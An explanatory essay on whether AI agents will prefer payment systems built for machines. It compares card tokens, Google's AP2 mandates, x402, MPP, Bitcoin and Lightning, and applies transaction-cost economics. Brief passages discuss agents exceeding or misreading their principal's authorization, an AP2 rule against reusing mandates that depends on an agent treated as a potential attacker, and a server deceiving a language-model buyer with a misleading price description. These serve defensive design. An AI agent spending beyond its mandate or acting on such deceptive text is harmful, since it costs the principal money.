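# Will AI agents prefer payment systems and institutions built for machines?

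## What it means for an AI agent to prefer a way of paying

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a job over several steps without a person approving each one. Agents now buy data, computing time and ordinary goods, and they can pay by card, from a prepaid account, or with digital tokens on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement. Banks and card companies designed the older systems for people, and several writers expect agents to move toward newer ones that suit software. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for putting agents' finances on blockchains, makes a strong version of this claim, saying that the scale and speed of agents have already "rendered human-mediated billing obsolete". Whether this claim, or a weaker one, is true depends on what makes a payment system suit software and what it means for a program to prefer one way of paying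 over another.

Suppose an investor asks an agent for a short report on Bitcoin, and the agent needs a figure that a data company sells for two cents. The investor has given the agent a credit card, a prepaid account with the data company, and a wallet holding five dollars in stablecoins. The investor is the agent's principal, the person it acts for.

Customers of Glassnode, which sells data on cryptocurrency markets, face nearly this choice. According to *x402*, a page of Glassnode's developer documentation, a customer can subscribe and send an API key (a password for programs) with each request. Or the customer can send no key and pay five cents per request for a market metric, or one cent for a description of which metrics exist. The data come back in the same format either way. The page is named after an open protocol in which a web server answers a request with a price and the buyer's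 software sends back a signed payment. A competitor, CoinGecko, also uses x402 and charges half a cent per request. Both companies call their pay-per-request services experimental and tell customers to use a subscription for production systems.

### What happens in a two-cent purchase

Cards are one payment rail, a system of rules, accounts and messages that moves money from payer to payee. Before issuing the investor a card, the bank had to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the identity checks that the law requires of banks and other financial firms. When the agent sends the card details to the data company, the bank approves or declines the charge. The money changes hands later, usually along with many other payments, in a step called settlement.

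The bank's approval is a form of authorization. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, published by the CPMI, a standard-setting committee of central banks, defines authorization as consent to conduct a transaction. An agent also needs the investor's consent, given as an instruction about what it may buy, such as "spend up to five dollars on data for this report". The bank may approve a charge that falls outside that instruction, or one that falls within it but wastes money. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, lists "misuse under valid authorization" among the field's unsolved problems.

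With a prepaid account, no payment rail carries the two cents for each lookup. The rail carried the twenty dollars that the investor paid the data company last month, when a person was there to fill in the form, and the lookup only lowers the balance in the company's own books. The white paper for x402, which promotes a competing system, lists five things a user has to do on the ordinary route: open an account, add a payment method, buy credits or a subscription, look after an API key, and pay. That list describes a first purchase. By the fiftieth lookup, the account already exists and the agent just sends the key.

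The remaining option is a wallet holding stablecoins, which are blockchain tokens designed to keep the value of a currency, usually the dollar. The U.S. *GENIUS Act* (2025) reserves the term "payment stablecoin" for tokens whose issuer must redeem them for a fixed amount of money. The main stablecoin in agent payments is USDC, issued by Circle. Whoever holds a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it, and holding the key oneself, rather than leaving it with a bank or other custodian, is called self-custody. The term fits agents slightly awkwardly, because the program may hold the key while the money belongs to the investor. The Act's definition of "person" ranges from individuals to trusts and unincorporated businesses but does not mention software. To pay for the two-cent lookup, the wallet signs a transfer and the blockchain records it within seconds, at which point the data company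 has its money.

The routes also differ in how a wrong figure can be corrected. A cardholder can dispute a charge weeks afterward, and the bank may take the money back from the seller. A blockchain has no such procedure, so the seller can return the two cents only by making a new payment. Finality, the point after which nobody can reverse a payment under the rail's own rules, comes early on a blockchain and late on a card. Legal finality can differ, since the CPMI glossary treats final settlement as "a legally defined moment", and a court may still be free to order the recipient to repay a transfer that the network will never undo.

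An institution here is a set of rules with a means of enforcing them, such as contract law, a card network's dispute process, or a registry that records which agents have cheated. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that markets need such rules to function, and that the existing ones "were built by and for human agents". A company has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued in its courts. AI agents had no comparable system of identity and registration when Hadfield and Koh wrote. An agent that bought a bad figure could not complain in its own name, so the investor would have to do it.

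### Readable, open, or out of reach

People who call a payment system "made for machines" may mean any of three properties, and the arguments for each are different.

A system is machine-legible if software can use it directly, through structured messages, with no page or form meant for a person. This doesn't require a blockchain. Visa (2026) published a specification that lets agents pay by card through the Machine Payments Protocol, a standard from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo. The agent asks for a resource, the seller's server replies with a price, and the agent authorizes the payment in the same exchange. Visa describes this as "No browser. No checkout redirect." The payment still runs on the ordinary card network, with Visa's own checks on who the agent is. Mastercard (2025) announced its Agent Pay program in April of that year. The program admits only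 agents that have registered and passed verification. Mastercard (2026) builds on it with Agent Pay for Machines, a companion service for small automated payments, and promises payments of fractions of a cent, a credential for every agent, and spending limits that software enforces. These launch announcements show what the companies designed, which is enough to distinguish machine legibility from other properties, but they don't show how much anyone uses these services.

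A system is permissionless if anyone who holds a cryptographic key can use it without an operator's approval. Public blockchains are the standard example. *Pay for services with x402*, a page in the documentation for Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, says that any agent with a funded wallet can pay any seller that uses the protocol, with no account or earlier relationship. But somebody has to obtain the USDC to fund the wallet, and an exchange that sells it for dollars will normally want to know who is buying. A permissionless system is also not necessarily machine-legible. Many cryptocurrency wallets open a window and wait for a person to click "confirm", so a program that can't press the button can't use them to pay, even though the network is open to everyone.

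We can therefore infer very little about which payment system an agent prefers from the type of money or protocol it uses. Agent Pay for Machines can settle in stablecoins as well as through cards and bank accounts, so the same kind of token that moves freely on a public blockchain can also move inside a service that rejects unknown agents. Circle's developer documentation calls x402 a "negotiation protocol" and says it is not itself a payment system. The protocol specifies how buyer and seller agree on a payment but leaves open how the money moves.

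"Beyond human control" should mean that nobody (principal, operator, issuer or court) can stop or undo payments in time to matter. Not all permissionless systems meet this definition, although enthusiasts and critics of blockchains both tend to assume they do. Under its access denial policy, for example, Circle can block any address on any blockchain where it issues USDC, and a blocked address can't send or receive the token. The company says it will do this only when the security of the network is at stake or when a law or legal order requires it. The *GENIUS Act* uses the term "lawful order" for official demands that an issuer seize, freeze or burn tokens or prevent their transfer. Bitcoin has no issuer to receive such an order. But even with Bitcoin, the investor in the example has some control, because they chose to put only five dollars in the wallet and can switch the agent off.

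People can also lose control of systems that vet everyone who enters. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, American financial markets, which investors reach through approved brokers, lost about $1 trillion in value over 15 minutes. Machines were trading faster than the people running the markets could respond, and Hadfield and Koh think automated trading likely made the fall worse.

The words "in time to matter" are important for stablecoins too. *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports that New York prosecutors complained that Circle had refused to freeze tokens without a court order. A stablecoin transfer can take seconds, so even when an issuer has the power to freeze tokens, a thief may move them first.

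*The Agent Economy* calls human billing obsolete because waiting for a person to approve each payment creates an impossible bottleneck when millions of agents are buying things every second. Even if we accept this, it supports machine-legible payments, not necessarily permissionless ones. An investor who sets a five-dollar limit in advance removes the bottleneck on a card as well as on a blockchain. The case for permissionless systems needs another premise, and the paper offers two. It says that agents will often deal with counterparties they have never met, and that card networks authorize every payment separately, which is a burden when payments are tiny and frequent. These claims about how agents will work and what payment systems cost could turn out to be true or false, but neither is a reason to want payments that nobody can stop.

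### Who is doing the preferring

The verb "prefer" is also ambiguous. "Agents prefer stablecoins" could describe a model's stated preference, an agent's choice in the middle of a job, or what has become common in the market. A different party makes the choice in each case.

Stated preference is what a model says it would choose when asked. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies to language models the distinction economists have long drawn between the preferences people report and the choices they make. When a researcher asks a model which money it would use, nobody buys anything, and the researcher decides what the options are and whether "no preference" is one of them. Including that option can affect how closely stated preferences match choices. In the experiments of *Mind the Gap* (2026), letting models give a neutral answer to abstract questions about their values brought their stated rankings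 much closer to the choices they made in concrete scenarios. When models could stay neutral in the scenarios as well, many kept answering "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation between stated rankings and choices fell to about zero or below.

Task choice is what an agent selects while carrying out a job. The closest model for studying it is *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), which had 20 language models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. The paper defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything, and that definition also works for payments. It criticizes an earlier study for treating models' answers about imaginary runaway trolleys as "revealed" preferences, since nothing followed from those answers. The paper's method applies to payments better than its results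 do, because the stakes were tasks and not money. Several models strongly favored an option because of its place in the list, so the researchers had to randomize the order and subtract the effect. Payment experiments need the same correction, because if the card were always listed first, this bias could look like a preference for cards.

In task choice, the model picks from options that other people set, and there may be only one. Coinbase's *How x402 Works* describes a sequence in which the seller's server sends the payment requirements and the buyer's wallet then signs a matching payment. CoinGecko's pay-per-request service accepts USDC on any of three blockchains, but Glassnode's accepts only USDC on the Base blockchain, so an agent that pays Glassnode that way shows almost no preference.

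People and firms mostly decide which ways of paying become common. Developers decide which payment tools an agent comes with, principals decide which of them to fund and up to what limit, and sellers decide what to accept. Hadfield and Koh expect market forces to drive how companies design and deploy agents, and payment tools are part of the design. *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026), from the trade publication PYMNTS, questions whether a corporate agent needs its own money; on that view, the company keeps the funds and gives the agent permission to draw on them. Regulation also affects these decisions. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (2026) notes that a firm's legal duties over payments do not disappear when the rail changes. A compliance department that cannot meet those duties on a given rail will rule it out, even if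 the agent would have chosen it.

So evidence of one kind is a poor guide to the others. When asked, the investor's agent might say that stablecoins are the best money for software, yet pay by card all year because its developer never installed a wallet. It might choose the wallet in a laboratory test where all three routes were funded, but never face that choice at work. Conversely, a million USDC payments would look the same on a public ledger whether the agents had weighed the alternatives each time or were all paying one seller that accepts nothing else.

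The three can affect each other. Models learn from what people write about money, so current payment habits can show up in the preferences that later models state. If developers start letting agents choose the payment rail, even a small bias in the choices agents make during tasks could shift a market when millions of them run the same model. Hadfield and Koh raise a similar possibility for shopping, where agents with a shared bias toward certain marketplaces could distort prices. How much this matters for payments depends on how often people let agents choose.

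Evidence can help answer three parts of the question. The first is which payment method an agent uses when it has a job and at least two funded methods that the seller accepts, and whether it keeps to that choice when the prices, the order of the options or the wording of the prompt change. If the investor's agent drops the stablecoin wallet as soon as the card becomes a fraction of a cent cheaper, it preferred the lower price. The second is which payment systems developers, principals and sellers make available to agents, and what costs and legal duties lead them to those choices. The third is control, meaning who can see a payment, stop it or get the money back on the systems that become more widely used, and how quickly.

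## How an agent pays: cards, delegated authorization, stablecoins and Bitcoin

Like x402, most published protocols for agent payments carry only messages, such as a price or proof of what the principal allowed, and rely on a card network or a blockchain to move the money. Companies tend to call all of this "payments" in their announcements, so the easiest way to distinguish the messages from the transfer of money is to follow particular purchases and see when the money moves.

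The investor's agent still needs to buy the two-cent figure. Suppose the investor also wants a pair of running shoes that costs $110, and tells the agent to buy them if the price falls below $100. A week later the shop cuts the price to $80. The data purchase takes seconds, and the seller can hold back the figure until it has the money. For the shoes, the agent has to provide a size and an address. Delivery takes several days, and the investor will probably pay before trying them on.

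### The shoes on a card

When someone buys $80 shoes by card on a website, the shop sends the card details and the amount to its payment processor, which passes them through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The bank checks the account, looks for signs of fraud, and approves or declines the payment within a second or two. Approval only reserves the $80. The shop normally claims the money when it ships the shoes, and the bank pays through the network a day or more later.

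An agent can do all this by typing the investor's card number into the checkout page, as long as the page doesn't change and the shop doesn't block bots. But the agent then holds a number that works almost anywhere, and the bank can't easily distinguish the agent from a thief who has the same number.

Visa and Mastercard deal with this through tokens, substitute card numbers that the network can match to the real card. Phone wallets already used tokens, but the agent version, which Mastercard calls an Agentic Token, is tied to a particular agent. The investor adds a card in the agent's app, the bank confirms the investor's identity, and the network issues the token. At the checkout, the agent sends the token with a code that works for one purchase. The bank can see which agent is paying, and the investor can cancel the token without cancelling the card. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published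 in October 2025, lets a shop that blocks scrapers still admit approved agents. The agent signs its web requests, and the shop checks the signature using a key it can look up.

The bank may still decline the charge or ask the investor to confirm it, which makes the agent wait. The token also doesn't record what the investor asked for, so a payment for the wrong shoes can pass every check.

The shop also needs details that a token doesn't carry, such as the size and the address. OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025 to send them, at first for purchases inside ChatGPT. The agent sends the shop's server a list of items. The server opens a checkout session, returns the price, tax and shipping options, and recalculates them whenever the agent changes the order. Once the buyer confirms, a payment provider issues a token that only this shop can charge,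 up to a maximum amount and before an expiry time. A $95 charge on a token limited to $80 would fail. The agent's side passes the token to the shop, which charges it through its own processor. The shop can still refuse the order, and it remains the legal seller.

To the bank, an ACP purchase is an ordinary card payment. When OpenAI first used the protocol, a person had to approve each purchase, so it wouldn't suit an investor who wants the agent to buy the shoes while they sleep.

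### Signing permission in advance

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also from September 2025, covers purchases made while the principal is away. It relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a principal has authorized an agent to buy and within what limits. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy the goods, and the Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for them. Both mandates start out "open", as a set of conditions, and the agent later produces "closed" versions tied to one finished order. Articles from 2025 mostly describe Intent and Cart Mandates, the names used in the first version.

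AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses almost the same example, shoes that an agent should buy once they cost less than $100. The process starts while the investor is still there:

1. The agent writes out what it thinks it should buy: this model, in this size, for under $100.
2. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model involved, shows these conditions to the investor, who approves them with a fingerprint or something similar.
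3. The trusted surface signs the open mandates. They include the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them would also need the agent's private key.
4. A week later, the agent finds the shoes for $80, and the shop sends it a signed description of the order.
5. The agent signs closed mandates containing a hash of that description, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the order.
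6. The agent sends the Payment Mandates to a credential provider, the company that supplies the investor's payment details. The provider checks the order against the conditions and issues a payment token.
7. The agent gives the shop the token and the Checkout Mandates. The shop makes its own check and has its processor charge the card.

After that, the payment follows the usual card process, except that the shop and its processor also send back signed receipts. If the conditions leave something unclear, for example because the shop only has the shoes in orange, the shop or the credential provider can return an error that requires the investor to approve the final order personally.

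Mandates are good evidence of what somebody signed, but they leave some gaps. The agent drafts the conditions, and AP2 does not specify how it should turn the investor's words into a draft, so any misreading stays in the mandate unless the investor notices it on the screen. The investor may not have signed the mandate either, because AP2 allows a "Trusted Agent Provider" arrangement in which the company behind the agent signs with its own key. A shop that accepts such a mandate is relying on that company's word that the investor agreed. AP2 also forbids using one open mandate for several orders, but this rule is an instruction to the agent, which the protocol treats as a potential attacker, so a careful credential provider would keep its own list of used mandates.

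When the buyer is present, much of this is unnecessary. According to the specification, an ordinary online checkout can often replace the flow in which a person approves the final order. AP2 also suits the two-cent lookup poorly. The rule against reuse seems to require one open mandate per successful purchase, so fifty lookups would need fifty mandates unless a developer writes a new type of condition for repeated small purchases, which AP2 allows.

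AP2 doesn't dictate how the $80 is paid, since its specification is "agnostic to the particular payment instrument used". The project publishes sample code for agents that buy in their principal's absence, one by card and another through x402. An investor could sign the same conditions on the same screen whether the agent pays through a bank or on a blockchain. So it doesn't make much sense to divide payment systems into those for humans and those for machines. Under AP2, a card network built for people accepts orders that software assembled overnight, and a stablecoin transfer may require a person's fingerprint first. Cards do have a head start, since AP2's documentation still lists digital currencies on its roadmap, alongside e-wallets and real-time bank transfers.

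Google has since handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The alliance announced in April that it would develop the protocol further, together with Verifiable Intent, a framework Mastercard built with Google for recording what a user authorized (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group writing the payment specifications. If AP2 becomes the common way for agents to prove their authority, the card networks will have had a large say in its design, even for purchases in stablecoins. Google released version 0.2 at the handover, and the documentation still listed that version in August 2026.

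### Two cents through x402

Under x402, the data company can sell the figure without knowing who the investor is. The agent's software requests the figure as if it were free. The server answers with status code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of the web reserved in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. The reply lists the payments the server would accept, each specifying a blockchain, a token, an amount, an address and a time limit. In the sample reply in x402's *Payment Schemes*, the price in USDC is "1000". USDC counts in millionths of a dollar, so that is a tenth of a cent, and the investor's figure would be priced at "20000", or two cents. Yoo (2026), in *x402 Open Payments. Open Governance*, calls the reply "an offer, not a charge", and no money has moved at this point.

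The agent's wallet then signs an authorization to transfer 20,000 of these units to the seller's address. The authorization expires at a set time and contains a one-time number that prevents anyone from using it twice. The software repeats its request with the authorization attached.

The server can check the authorization itself, but x402's *Facilitator* recommends leaving this to a facilitator, a third party that checks signed payments and submits them to the blockchain. The facilitator first confirms that the payment matches the price, without moving any money. The server then prepares the figure and asks the facilitator to settle the payment. The facilitator submits the transfer, waits for the blockchain to confirm it, and reports to the server, which only then releases the figure with a receipt. If settlement fails, the agent gets another 402 response instead of the figure.

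The facilitator never holds the two cents, and under x402's *Exact Scheme*, the method for fixed prices, it can't redirect them because the signature covers the seller's address. It can refuse to submit the transfer, and the seller then needs another facilitator or its own connection to the blockchain. No bank approves the purchase. The investor doesn't approve it individually either, but consented beforehand by putting five dollars in the wallet and perhaps setting rules for what the wallet may sign.

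If the seller's reply lists several payment options, x402's software kit selects one that uses a blockchain and payment scheme the developer has installed support for, so the model might not make any choice itself.

A seller can deliver without being paid. Checking a payment doesn't reserve the money, so a buyer with two cents in its wallet could authorize two-cent payments to ten sellers at once. Nine of them would go unpaid, though they would still have the data they sold. Solana, one of the blockchains that x402 supports, has another known problem. If a buyer submits the same payment several times before the network confirms it, the facilitator may report success each time, and the buyer gets several items for the price of one. The standard software prevents this by keeping a record of recent payments for 120 seconds. A seller who settles payments without a facilitator has to build the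 same protection.

The main risk for the buyer is a wrong amount, since any refund depends on the seller. Older x402 documentation calls the fixed-price method a push payment, which is slightly odd because the buyer signs the transfer but the seller's side submits it, much as a shop deposits a check.

This order of events protects the agent better when it buys data than when it buys shoes, because a server can prepare a figure, collect the money and release the figure in a single exchange, while a shop can only confirm that it has accepted the order, collect $80 and promise to ship. The basic x402 exchange also has no fields for a shoe size or an address, so the shop would need something like ACP to take the order.

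Separate schemes handle payments whose amount is unknown in advance or very small. With "upto", the agent authorizes a maximum and the seller charges for actual use, which suits a service priced by the amount of text it generates. With "batch-settlement", the agent sets money aside once and with each request signs a promise to pay a small amount, and the seller collects the total later.

#### Who controls x402

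Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many of the open-source projects the internet runs on, announced in July that Coinbase had finished handing over x402 and that a new x402 Foundation was operating with 40 members. They include Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Stripe, Google, Circle and Coinbase. Block joined in September, according to PYMNTS's *Block Joins Push to Standardize Agentic Payments* (2026).

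Under the Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, members pay into a fund whose governing board can change the fund's charter if the Linux Foundation agrees. Technical work is open to anyone, member or not. This is a real change from ownership by one company, but a list of members doesn't show who writes the code, and Coinbase's engineers could still write most of it.

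Yoo treats the broad membership as a sign of adoption, but it seems like weak evidence because the same companies are joining nearly every protocol. Stripe co-wrote a competing one, and Visa and Mastercard help run the work on AP2. It makes sense for a payments company to join them all so that it doesn't miss whichever one wins.

The announcement also describes x402 as supporting payments "from traditional cards to stablecoins". Card support looks like an ambition. *Payment Schemes* names only blockchains as networks, and in the older documentation the answer to a question about card deposits is "Not natively", although other companies could build a connection. Yoo's slides do list cards among the possible networks, with the warning that a design open to every network has not been "universally implemented".

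### The same exchange with a choice of rail

Stripe and Tempo's Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) uses the same 402 reply. According to MPP's *Protocol overview*, the server sends a "challenge", the agent's software pays or signs and repeats the request with a "credential", and the server returns the data with a receipt. If the challenge specifies Tempo as the payment method, the agent pays in stablecoins on Tempo's blockchain. If it specifies a card, the credential contains an encrypted network token, according to Cloudflare, and the two cents go through the bank's approval and later settlement. Whether a two-cent card charge is worthwhile depends on the fees. MPP's documentation lists both Tempo and card payments through Stripe as ready for production.

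With MPP, one server can offer several payment methods at once and also accept x402 payments at the same address. MPP's makers present this breadth as the main reason to choose it over x402. They have an interest in saying so, but their description of x402 as a protocol for blockchains matches x402's own documentation.

MPP can handle the investor's fifty lookups in a session. The agent sets aside a dollar at the start and signs a voucher with each request, typically for the running total: two cents, four cents, six cents. The dollar backs the vouchers, and the seller can check them without using the blockchain, then settle the final amount at the end. If the agent stops after ten lookups, the seller collects twenty cents and the agent gets the rest back.

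An MPP challenge can include a plain-language description, and a dishonest server could write "market data, two cents" there while setting the price at two dollars in the part the wallet signs. MPP requires the buyer's software to check the actual amount, recipient and currency, and never to rely on the description. This matters a good deal when the buyer is a language model, because the description is the easiest part for it to read.

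An agent could also pay twice by mistake. A server normally answers a failed payment with a new 402 request for payment, and an automatic buyer may pay whenever it receives one. If a Tempo payment has already been used, the server should instead return a 403, which doesn't request payment. An agent can also receive a 403 after a valid payment if the seller's policy denies it access, in which case the investor has spent two cents without getting the figure.

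An agent that can pay this way may still need an account. *The "Payment" HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Ryan, Moxey and colleagues, 2026), the protocol's core specification, tells servers to check the login first when they require both a login and a payment. Its "Client Payment Preferences" section lets the buyer's software tell a server which payment methods it prefers. This may be the most literal sense in which an agent can prefer a payment system, though a developer could set the preferences once and never revisit them.

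No group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted this document, although MPP's website calls it the "IETF Specification". The version of September 9, 2026 is an individual draft by three people from Tempo and two from Stripe, and it expires in March 2027 unless renewed. Companies can already use it, and do, and anyone can publish a new payment method for MPP without the IETF's approval. But Stripe and Tempo still control the core, whereas Coinbase and Google have at least formally given up control of their protocols.

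### Paying in bitcoin

A direct Bitcoin payment involves the fewest parties, with no bank, issuer or facilitator. The seller provides an address and an amount, the agent's wallet signs a transaction and sends it to the network, and a miner includes it in a block. A new block appears about every ten minutes on average. Each one makes the payment harder to reverse, because an attacker would have to redo the work behind the payment's block and every later one faster than the rest of the network can add more. By convention, cautious sellers wait for six blocks, or about an hour. A shoe shop can easily wait that long, since it wouldn't ship the order any sooner.

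The two-cent payment can't practically be made this way, even if we ignore fees. By default, Bitcoin's standard software won't pass on payments below a "dust" limit, which for one common type of address is 294 satoshis (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin). Two cents falls below that limit whenever a bitcoin costs more than about $7,000, as it has for years. An earlier attempt by the company 21.co to combine Bitcoin with the 402 code failed in 2016. Yoo blames high transaction costs and a lack of buyers who saw any reason to pay for data in bitcoin, and thinks software agents may now be those buyers.

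The Lightning Network handles small amounts by keeping most payments off the blockchain. Two parties lock up bitcoin in a shared "channel" and then pay each other by exchanging signed updates of who owns how much. Either can close the channel at any time by publishing the latest update. The agent doesn't need a direct channel with the data company, because other participants can forward the payment.

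The agent and the data company don't have to trust the intermediaries that forward a payment. The data company generates a secret number and sends the agent an invoice containing the amount and a hash of the secret, from which nobody can work out the secret. The agent's software finds a path, perhaps through one intermediary, and offers the intermediary two cents plus a small fee if it can produce the secret before a deadline. The intermediary makes the data company the same offer, without the fee. The data company has to reveal the secret to collect, and the intermediary then uses it to collect from the agent. This usually takes seconds, and the agent keeps the secret as its receipt.

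L402, a protocol from Lightning Labs, connects this to the web. The server's 402 reply contains an invoice and an access pass, and the pass works only with the secret. MPP also lists Lightning among its payment methods, so an agent could pay in bitcoin through a protocol that Stripe helped write.

A Lightning payment fails when no path has enough money available in the right direction. The agent keeps its money but has to try another way. An unresponsive intermediary can also tie up a payment until its deadline, sometimes for hours. And someone has to watch the channel, because the other party could try to close it with an outdated balance. Many developers use a hosted wallet to avoid running this software themselves. A company then holds the bitcoin and may ask who its customer is, so the agent again depends on an account, which it was supposed to be able to avoid.

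No foundation or company runs either network. Teams that write competing Lightning software agree on common specifications, and the operators decide which software to use.

### The routes compared

The table lists MPP by card and MPP by stablecoin separately because they share very little beyond a message format. AP2 has no row because, apart from its approval screen, it has the properties of whichever rail the agent uses. The last column covers only the payment, not how somebody funded the wallet.

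| Route | Machine-legible? | Permissionless entry? | Finality | Human or company account needed to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number typed into a shop's page | Low: the agent has to operate a page made for people | No | Late: the cardholder can dispute the charge for weeks | Yes |
| Card with an agent token, including through ACP | High, where the shop supports it | No: the bank approves the cardholder and the network approves the agent | Late, as with any card | Yes |
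| MPP by card | High | No | Late, as with any card | Yes |
| MPP by stablecoin on Tempo | High | Mostly: a funded wallet is enough unless the seller requires a login | Early for a single charge; at final settlement for a session | No |
| x402 with USDC, fixed price | High | Mostly: a funded wallet is enough, but a facilitator can refuse to submit the payment | Early: once the blockchain confirms the transfer | No |
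| Bitcoin, direct | Medium: wallet software can pay, but the seller needs a separate way to send the price | Yes | Gradual: about an hour for a cautious seller | No |
| Lightning | High, with L402 or MPP | Yes with one's own software; often no with a hosted wallet | Early: once the seller reveals the secret | No with one's own software; usually yes with a hosted wallet |

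## What a payment costs a machine and what it costs a person

If the investor's agent paid for the two-cent figure by card, the data company would owe about 30 cents in fees. If the agent paid in USDC on the Base blockchain, the fee would be about a tenth of a cent. People who expect agents to abandon cards often start from this difference, but fees are only part of what a purchase costs. Economists have been identifying the other parts since the 1930s.

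### The cost of using a market

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that companies exist because using a market has costs. A manufacturer could rely on prices and buy every hour of labor and every component on the open market, but somebody would have to find out the prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A company avoids some of this work by replacing many short contracts, such as a new pay agreement for every task, with one long contract that sets general limits and leaves the details until later.

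The investor's prepaid account works much the same way. The twenty dollars covers a thousand lookups, and nobody has to decide in advance which figures the agent will request. Coase also noticed that a sales tax falls on trades between firms but not on the same work done inside one firm, so it encourages firms to grow. A fixed card fee similarly gives buyers and sellers a reason to use prepaid accounts, because the data company owes it on every card payment but not on a prepaid lookup.

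Oliver Williamson developed Coase's idea into a theory of which arrangements suit which transactions. In *Transaction-Cost Economics* (1979), he described transactions by how uncertain they are, how often they recur, and how much the parties must invest in things useful only for that relationship. The danger is opportunism, or "self-interest seeking with guile", such as a seller lying about quality or raising the price once the buyer can't easily leave. Special safeguards cost money to set up, which the parties can recover more easily if they trade often. Standard goods rarely need such safeguards, because a disappointed buyer can go elsewhere.

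The data figure is close to a standard good, since several companies sell similar figures. The running shoes are riskier, because the investor can't try them on before paying. A prepaid balance is a small investment in the relationship with one seller. If the data company doubles its prices, the investor has to accept them or try to get the remaining money back.

Williamson (2009), in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, says that a transaction cost helps to explain a choice only if it differs between the alternatives. He gave this rule to address critics' early complaint, which he accepted, that anyone with enough imagination could find a transaction cost to explain any outcome. An agent that saves the investor an hour of comparing data companies saves that hour whether it pays by card or in USDC, so the saving is a reason to use an agent but not to use a blockchain.

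### Deciding whether something is worth two cents

Engineers in the 1990s hoped that cheaper technology would make micropayments, payments of a few cents or less, part of everyday life online. Szabo's *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs* (1999) argued that it wouldn't, because even if the payment system itself cost nothing, the mental effort of deciding whether something is worth its price would still put people off. That decision is hard because people don't know how much money they will have later or what else they will want. They often can't judge a product before buying it, and they can't compare it with everything else the money could buy.

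If the investor's time is worth $30 an hour, ten seconds spent deciding whether to buy the figure cost about eight cents, four times the figure's price. To buy fifty figures this way, the investor would spend $1 on data and more than $4 worth of time deciding. Szabo thought this was why customers liked flat fees, which need only one decision and also protect them from an unexpectedly large bill.

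So far he has been right about people. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, notes that micropayments didn't catch on even after cryptocurrencies had lowered transaction costs. Micropayments may do better with agents, according to the survey, because agents can evaluate a small purchase much faster than a person can, and users can set a policy instead of approving every payment.

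Szabo had doubts about "intelligent agents". He wrote that people had no good way to tell software what they wanted, and that a customer can't easily know whose interests an agent serves because somebody else programs it. Checking might take as much effort as reading an itemized bill. Language models have made the first problem much smaller, since the investor can now type an instruction. They have done little to help a customer know whose interests the agent serves, particularly when the company that supplies the agent also runs the shop.

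Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to make it much cheaper to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor whether the other side keeps to them. But they note that an agent may still get its principal's wishes wrong, either because the principal can't state them fully or because the agent misinterprets them. Both problems get worse when the principal cares about many things. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while someone buying one may also care about the commute, the schools and the age of the building. By the same reasoning, an agent can make nearly all the decisions when buying a data lookup but fewer when buying a pair of shoes.

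They also describe the demand for agents as derived demand. People have software compile a list of gas grill prices because they want a good grill. The same goes for the way an agent pays. The investor wants the report on Bitcoin, and an agent that serves the investor well will use whichever payment rail leaves the investor best off. So card rewards and refund rights still affect the agent's choice, even though the agent itself doesn't benefit from them.

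### The cost of one purchase

The cost of a purchase at price V, beyond the price itself, can be written as a sum:

C = F + pV + A + S/N + xV + L + M

- F is the fixed fee for each payment, and p is the percentage fee.
- A is the attention that somebody spends on deciding.
- S is the cost of setting up an account, card or wallet, and N is the number of purchases that share it.
- x is the percentage lost in converting currencies.
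- L is the expected loss from error or fraud: the chance that something goes wrong, times the money that nobody recovers.
- M is supervision, the cost of checking what the agent bought.

The sum includes both the buyer's and the seller's costs, because the seller usually pays the card fees even though the buyer chooses how to pay.

Attention (A) falls the most when the buyer is software, but not to zero, because running the model costs money and the investor still has to write the instruction.

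Set-up costs (S) may also fall, depending on the payment method. With x402, somebody has to create and fund a wallet once, and that cost is spread over every later purchase from any seller, whereas the cost of opening a prepaid account is spread only over purchases from one seller. If opening the account takes five minutes of the investor's time, worth $2.50, it adds half a cent to each lookup over 500 lookups, but the full $2.50 if the investor makes only one. Cards have a low set-up cost per purchase because one card works almost everywhere, but their fixed fee makes them expensive for tiny purchases.

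The processor charges the same payment fees (F and p) and conversion cost (x) whether a person or software makes the purchase. NerdWallet's *Stripe Fees* lists an extra 1.5% for international cards and another 1% for converting currencies, which would add $2 to the fees on the $80 shoes. Two parties who both use dollars can avoid these charges with a stablecoin. If one of them uses euros, somebody has to convert between euros and USDC. Coinbase's *Pricing* advertises free purchases of USDC to developers, but adds that "Exchange fees apply for users."

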